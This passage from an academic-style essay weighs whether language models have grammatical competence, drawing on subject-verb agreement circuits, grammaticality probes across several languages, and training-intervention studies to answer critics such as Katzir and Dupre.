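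The other distinction is between what is correct and what is likely. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) give the example of GPT-2, which assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. People can tell that the first is wrong and the second merely unusual. Danny Fox and Katzir argue that both distinctions belong to all the best theories of human linguistic cognition, so a system without them is a poor theory of it. Katzir and his co-authors restate this case in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) but grant that interpretability research might uncover a notion of correctness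 inside the models.

Language models learn from what people write, and the philosopher Gabe Dupre thinks there is a wide gap between that and competence. Grindrod (2024) sets out Dupre's reasons in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*. The grammar of English would be far more complicated if it had to cover some ordinary utterances, such as "You're going where?" and "Had lunch at Franky's earlier", so linguists have reason to treat them as learned exceptions. Dupre also doubts that a system trained to predict words in sequence could recover the hierarchical structures that linguists posit. And linguists test their theories against other languages, neurobiology and evolution, none of which is part of a model's training.

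Against the second point, Grindrod argues that researchers can recover dependency trees from models' activations. But a probe can recover a tree that the model does not use, which weakens the reply. The first point assumes a particular kind of linguistic theory. Millière stresses that Dupre's whole argument depends on a wide gap between competence and performance, which many linguists reject. Dupre accepts that a model could learn human-like rules from text, though he would find it surprising.

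There is also evidence that models do more than reproduce human performance. They learn from text that contains people's grammatical mistakes, yet according to Millière the larger models hardly ever make any. The larger models also predict human reading times less well than GPT-2 small does, although they predict the next word better. If training on human text only taught models to reproduce human performance, the better-trained models should match that performance more closely.

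Dupre and Katzir mostly ask whether a model can teach us about human competence. Dupre is right that a complete account of how Pythia-1b makes verbs agree would not show that people do it the same way. But the account could still explain Pythia-1b's own competence. A model that treats "You're going where?" as an ordinary sentence has learned a different system from the one a generative linguist describes, but someone can still try to explain that system.

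Conversely, Ladyman and Nefdt point out in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that a scientific model can be useful without revealing any mechanism. The best Earth-centred astronomical models predicted the planets' positions accurately. Someone might likewise use a language model to predict which English sentences people will accept, without knowing how the model does it.

Ramchand (2025), who also denies that language models can replace linguistic theory, urges generative linguists to develop a theory of how competence is linked to performance. Without such a theory, it is hard to decide whether a head that affects the verb belongs to the grammar or only to its use.

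### Finite mechanisms and unbounded grammars

Brains and language models are both finite. Nobody could understand a sentence with a thousand clauses nested inside one another, but linguists still attribute unbounded competence to people by setting aside limits of memory and time. Futrell and Mahowald see no reason to treat networks differently. They argue that, given enough evidence from performance, one can infer an underlying formal structure whether a brain or a network implements it. Linguists already infer such structure from people's judgements of sentences, even though word frequency, memory and plausibility also affect those judgements.

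The computational linguist Marco Baroni, in a passage that Grindrod quotes, regards an untrained architecture as a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars, and the network trained on one language as a grammar of that language. On this view, a complete description of the trained network would also describe a competence. But listing the roughly one billion parameters of Pythia-1b would explain very little. Even if Baroni is right, we would still need a shorter description that shows why the network accepts the sentences it does.

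An idealisation also needs some support from the mechanism. A child who has learned to add in columns may start making mistakes at 20 digits, but we credit her with a rule that covers all numbers because she repeats the same steps in each column, and more paper would let her go further without learning anything new. More paper wouldn't help a child who has memorised every sum up to 12 + 12. The two might give identical answers on a test of small sums, so we have to know how each child adds to decide which one has the general ability.

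A circuit can therefore be evidence about competence as well as performance. An attention head applies the same weights at every position, so a head that fetches a plural signal from three words back can in principle fetch one from 20 words back by the same steps. This supports applying the account of the agreement circuit to longer sentences, and the circuit's sufficiency did stay above 80 per cent with longer distractors.

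Millière cites a proof by Hahn (2020) that attention cannot model hierarchical structure in general unless the number of layers or heads grows with the length of the input. Later work showed that transformers can handle hierarchies of limited depth, which are the only kind people use. But each added layer has its own weights and would have to learn its own steps, so showing that a transformer handles two levels of nesting does not show that it would handle ten if it were larger.

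*Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025) tested four models on nested clauses. GPT-4 was highly accurate even with three or four levels, where people do badly, and the study suggests that it was approaching pure competence, a grammar without human limits on memory. The result counts against the idea that language models must fail on such sentences. But it only shows performance at a small, fixed depth, and nobody can check whether GPT-4 repeats the same steps at each level because its internal workings are not open to inspection.

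Katzir's claim that more time doesn't help a model rested on conversations with an early version of ChatGPT. Many newer systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them reuse their layers, somewhat as a reader can work through a sentence with a pencil. If those steps reliably corrected misreadings, that would be evidence of the gap between competence and performance that Katzir says models lack.

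Millière suggests looking for the gap inside the model. A model might, for example, be able to represent a grammatical feature but sometimes represent it wrongly. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) trained a probe to read grammatical number from the activations of an LSTM. In sentences where the network gave the wrong verb a higher probability than the right one, they shifted its activations slightly in the direction that would make the probe give the right answer, and the network's accuracy improved. Evidently the later steps of agreement worked, and the network had represented the number wrongly.

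The researchers supplied the right answer in this experiment, so it does not show that the network already had it. Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM is a better example, because it had usually stored the right grammatical number even when it predicted the wrong verb. Millière mentions competition between circuits as another case in which a model may have an ability that doesn't show in its outputs. Both cases weaken the claim that a model's errors always reflect its competence, and finding them required looking inside the model.

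Interventions can also act on a model's representation of the structure that a rule depends on. Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) altered the information in BERT about whether a word was inside a relative clause, and its choice of verb changed as English grammar requires. Marks and colleagues found features in Pythia-70m that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase, and others that carry the subject's number past that clause or phrase. Neither result fully explains how a model identifies the subject, but both concern the part of agreement that the circuit in Pythia-1b does not cover.

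Millière warns that critics sometimes demand near-perfect accuracy before they credit a model with competence, while excusing people's mistakes as performance errors. Futrell and Mahowald cite a figure of 85 per cent for people's accuracy in producing the right verb in sentences with attractors. If people can make mistakes at that rate and still know English, critics need a further argument before they count a model's mistakes against its competence.

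### A mechanism that predicted errors

If a mechanism explains competence, it should show where an ability ends as well as how it works. Lakretz and colleagues tested this with nested sentences, in the follow-up to their study of number units. Take this opening:

The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are …

It contains two dependencies. "Are" must agree with "keys", and inside the relative clause "holds" must agree with "man", although "near the cabinets" separates them. The inner dependency is shorter, so one might expect it to be easier.

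The LSTM's mechanism leads to the opposite prediction. While its long-range units store the number of "keys" for the main verb, they cannot also store the number of "man". The network therefore has to rely on its short-range units for the inner verb, and these track the number of the most recent noun, "cabinets". It should get "are" right but wrongly give "hold" a higher probability than "holds".

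The network did fail in this way. Lakretz and colleagues then gave people the same kinds of sentences and asked them to spot agreement errors. People and the network showed very similar patterns of mistakes, and both had particular trouble with long inner dependencies. But people did better than chance on these, while the network did worse. A system that had only lost the information that "man" is singular would guess, and be right about half the time. The network's errors were systematic, as one would expect if it was using the wrong noun.

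This is one of the clearest cases of a mechanism explaining the limits of a competence. The mechanism suggests that another long-range unit would not be enough for the network to handle nested sentences. Unlike the column-adding child, who needs only more paper, the network would also need a new procedure for deciding which unit stores which subject and which one to consult at each verb. From the outputs alone, someone could have concluded instead that nested sentences overload the network's memory, as they do ours.

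The comparison with people calls for some caution because, as Millière notes, mismatched experimental conditions can make a model look worse than it is. People in such experiments usually receive instructions and practice that a network does not. The result also concerns only one small LSTM. A transformer has no such memory cells to fill up, so its limits presumably have other causes.

### Grammatical or merely probable?

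Katzir's second distinction, between likely and grammatical, is easier to test on modern models. He has called it "entirely foreign" to them. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the activations of six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

Researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged versions, using the model's activations at the last token. Its training data included no examples written by linguists. On BLiMP and two other English collections, the probe separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences better than the model's probabilities did.

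On tests of plausibility, where both sentences are grammatical but one describes something odd, probability did better than the probe. This is the most persuasive of the English results, because if the probe were simply a better estimate of how likely a sentence is, it should have done better on these tests too.

Wang and colleagues also tested the English-trained probe on six other languages. The table gives results for the smallest and largest of the four models in this test. For single sentences, the score is the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable sentence ranks above a randomly chosen unacceptable one. For pairs, it is the share of pairs in which the acceptable sentence ranks higher. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

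| Language and test | Llama-3.2-1B, probability | Llama-3.2-1B, probe | Gemma-2-9B, probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish, single | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch, single | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Dutch, pairs | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Italian, single | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian, single | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese, single | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
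| Chinese, single | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Chinese, pairs | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The probe usually scores higher than probability, and by more in the larger model. The models therefore represent something about grammaticality in a similar way across quite different languages. But many of the probe's scores are modest. A score of 0.70 means it puts three in ten combinations of sentences in the wrong order. Probability does better than the probe on the Dutch pairs in all four models, which makes sense because matched pairs remove much of what makes probability misleading. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English one, perhaps because English dominates the models' training text.

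The probe's advantage may come partly from the weakness of the measure it was compared with. Wang and colleagues corrected probability for sentence length but not for word frequency, which caused the problem with the snails and crustaceans. A measure that corrected for both would be harder to outperform.

The probe's scores correlate only weakly or moderately with probability, at between 0.23 and 0.31 on BLiMP. This alone proves little, since two noisy measures of the same thing can also correlate weakly. But giving the probe the sentence's probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its performance. The activations already contain information about probability, and a second probe could recover much of it from the last token.

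Wang and colleagues then asked whether a few neurons, meaning single numbers in the layers' output vectors, hold the signal. They joined the vectors from all layers and trained a probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, then trained a new probe on the numbers whose weights stayed nonzero. The new probe worked well on BLiMP with only about ten numbers, or 0.01 per cent of the total. Numbers chosen at random also worked to some extent, but the selected ones had a growing advantage as the sets got smaller.

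If random sets of neurons carry some of the signal, it must be spread widely through the network, and the penalty picked out ten neurons where it is easy to read. We therefore cannot conclude that those ten contain the model's sense of grammaticality. Wang and colleagues did not alter those neurons to see whether the model's predictions changed, so they have not shown that the model depends on them.

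The same gap limits the reply to Katzir. The study makes it hard to maintain that nothing inside these models distinguishes grammatical sentences from likely ones. But he could answer that people use the distinction, whereas the models may only contain information from which a researcher can reconstruct it. Researchers could settle this by shifting the activations along the probe's direction partway through a sentence and checking whether the model gave ungrammatical continuations less probability but still favored plausible continuations as strongly as before.

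He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, distinguish competence from performance in a similar way. They treat the probabilities a model assigns as evidence of performance, and what probes can recover from its layers as evidence of competence. The two measures gave different results on minimal pairs. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved performance but barely changed competence. The models did better with linguistic form than with meaning on both measures.

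The result on instruction tuning is what we would expect if the extra training helped models make better use of information they already had. But a probe's accuracy doesn't by itself show competence, because information that never affects a model's output gives it no ability and doesn't meet the causal standard for tacit knowledge. He and colleagues have good evidence that a model's probabilities understate the information in its activations, but whether that extra information is competence depends on whether anything in the model uses it.

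### Why the ability arose

Even a circuit that explained exactly what a model can do with grammar would not explain why the model learned to do it. Different training histories could produce the same final weights, and the parts responsible for the ability at the end of training may not be the ones that made learning it possible. In Pythia-1b, for example, the main agreement head contributed almost nothing when the model first mastered agreement. To find out what caused the ability, researchers have to change the training and see how the ability changes.

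In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), Chen and colleagues tested whether syntactic attention helps models of the BERT type learn grammar. During ordinary training, some attention heads abruptly begin to link words that are also linked in the sentence's dependency tree, and accuracy on the grammar benchmark BLiMP then jumps. This order suggests that the syntactic attention helps produce the grammatical ability, but something else could have caused both. Chen and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective that discouraged attention between syntactically linked words. Models trained under this penalty throughout developed weaker grammatical abilities, so the attention pattern does seem to matter for learning grammar. But suppressing it only briefly, early in training, produced a better model in the end. The researchers infer that syntactic attention competes with other useful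 strategies while the model is learning.

The penalty may have done some unintended harm, since words linked in a sentence's syntax tree are often worth attending to for other reasons, such as meaning. Still, the benefit of brief suppression illustrates what we can miss by studying only the finished circuit. Ablating the same heads after training would presumably just have made the model worse, which wouldn't have suggested that delaying their development could help.

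Researchers can answer a different part of the question by changing the training text. Millière and Buckner describe work by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who trained models only on text in which the verb directly follows its subject. The models still chose the right verb when many words separated it from its subject. Models therefore don't need examples of long-distance agreement to learn it. Researchers could not have learned this from a circuit in an ordinary model, because ordinary text contains both kinds of sentence.

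The architecture contributes too. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models learn "impossible" languages, which break principles that all human languages follow, as easily as real ones. Millière reports that Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models on English and on versions of it with scrambled word order, and found that the models learned ordinary English most efficiently and randomly shuffled sentences least efficiently. If so, the architecture favours some kinds of language before training, and discovering that would require comparing how models learn several languages.

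Experiments like these are evidence about how children learn only if the models learn under similar conditions. Large models learn from thousands of times as much language as a child hears, so their success does not show that a child could learn grammar without innate knowledge of it. Ziv and colleagues are sceptical of language models as theories of the mind, but they propose using them as stand-ins for theories of learning that assume little built-in knowledge of language, to test whether a given pattern could be learned from a given body of text. In work that Millière reviews, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that models learn most of the syntactic and semantic features tested from 10 to 100 million words, which is much closer to the amount a child hears.
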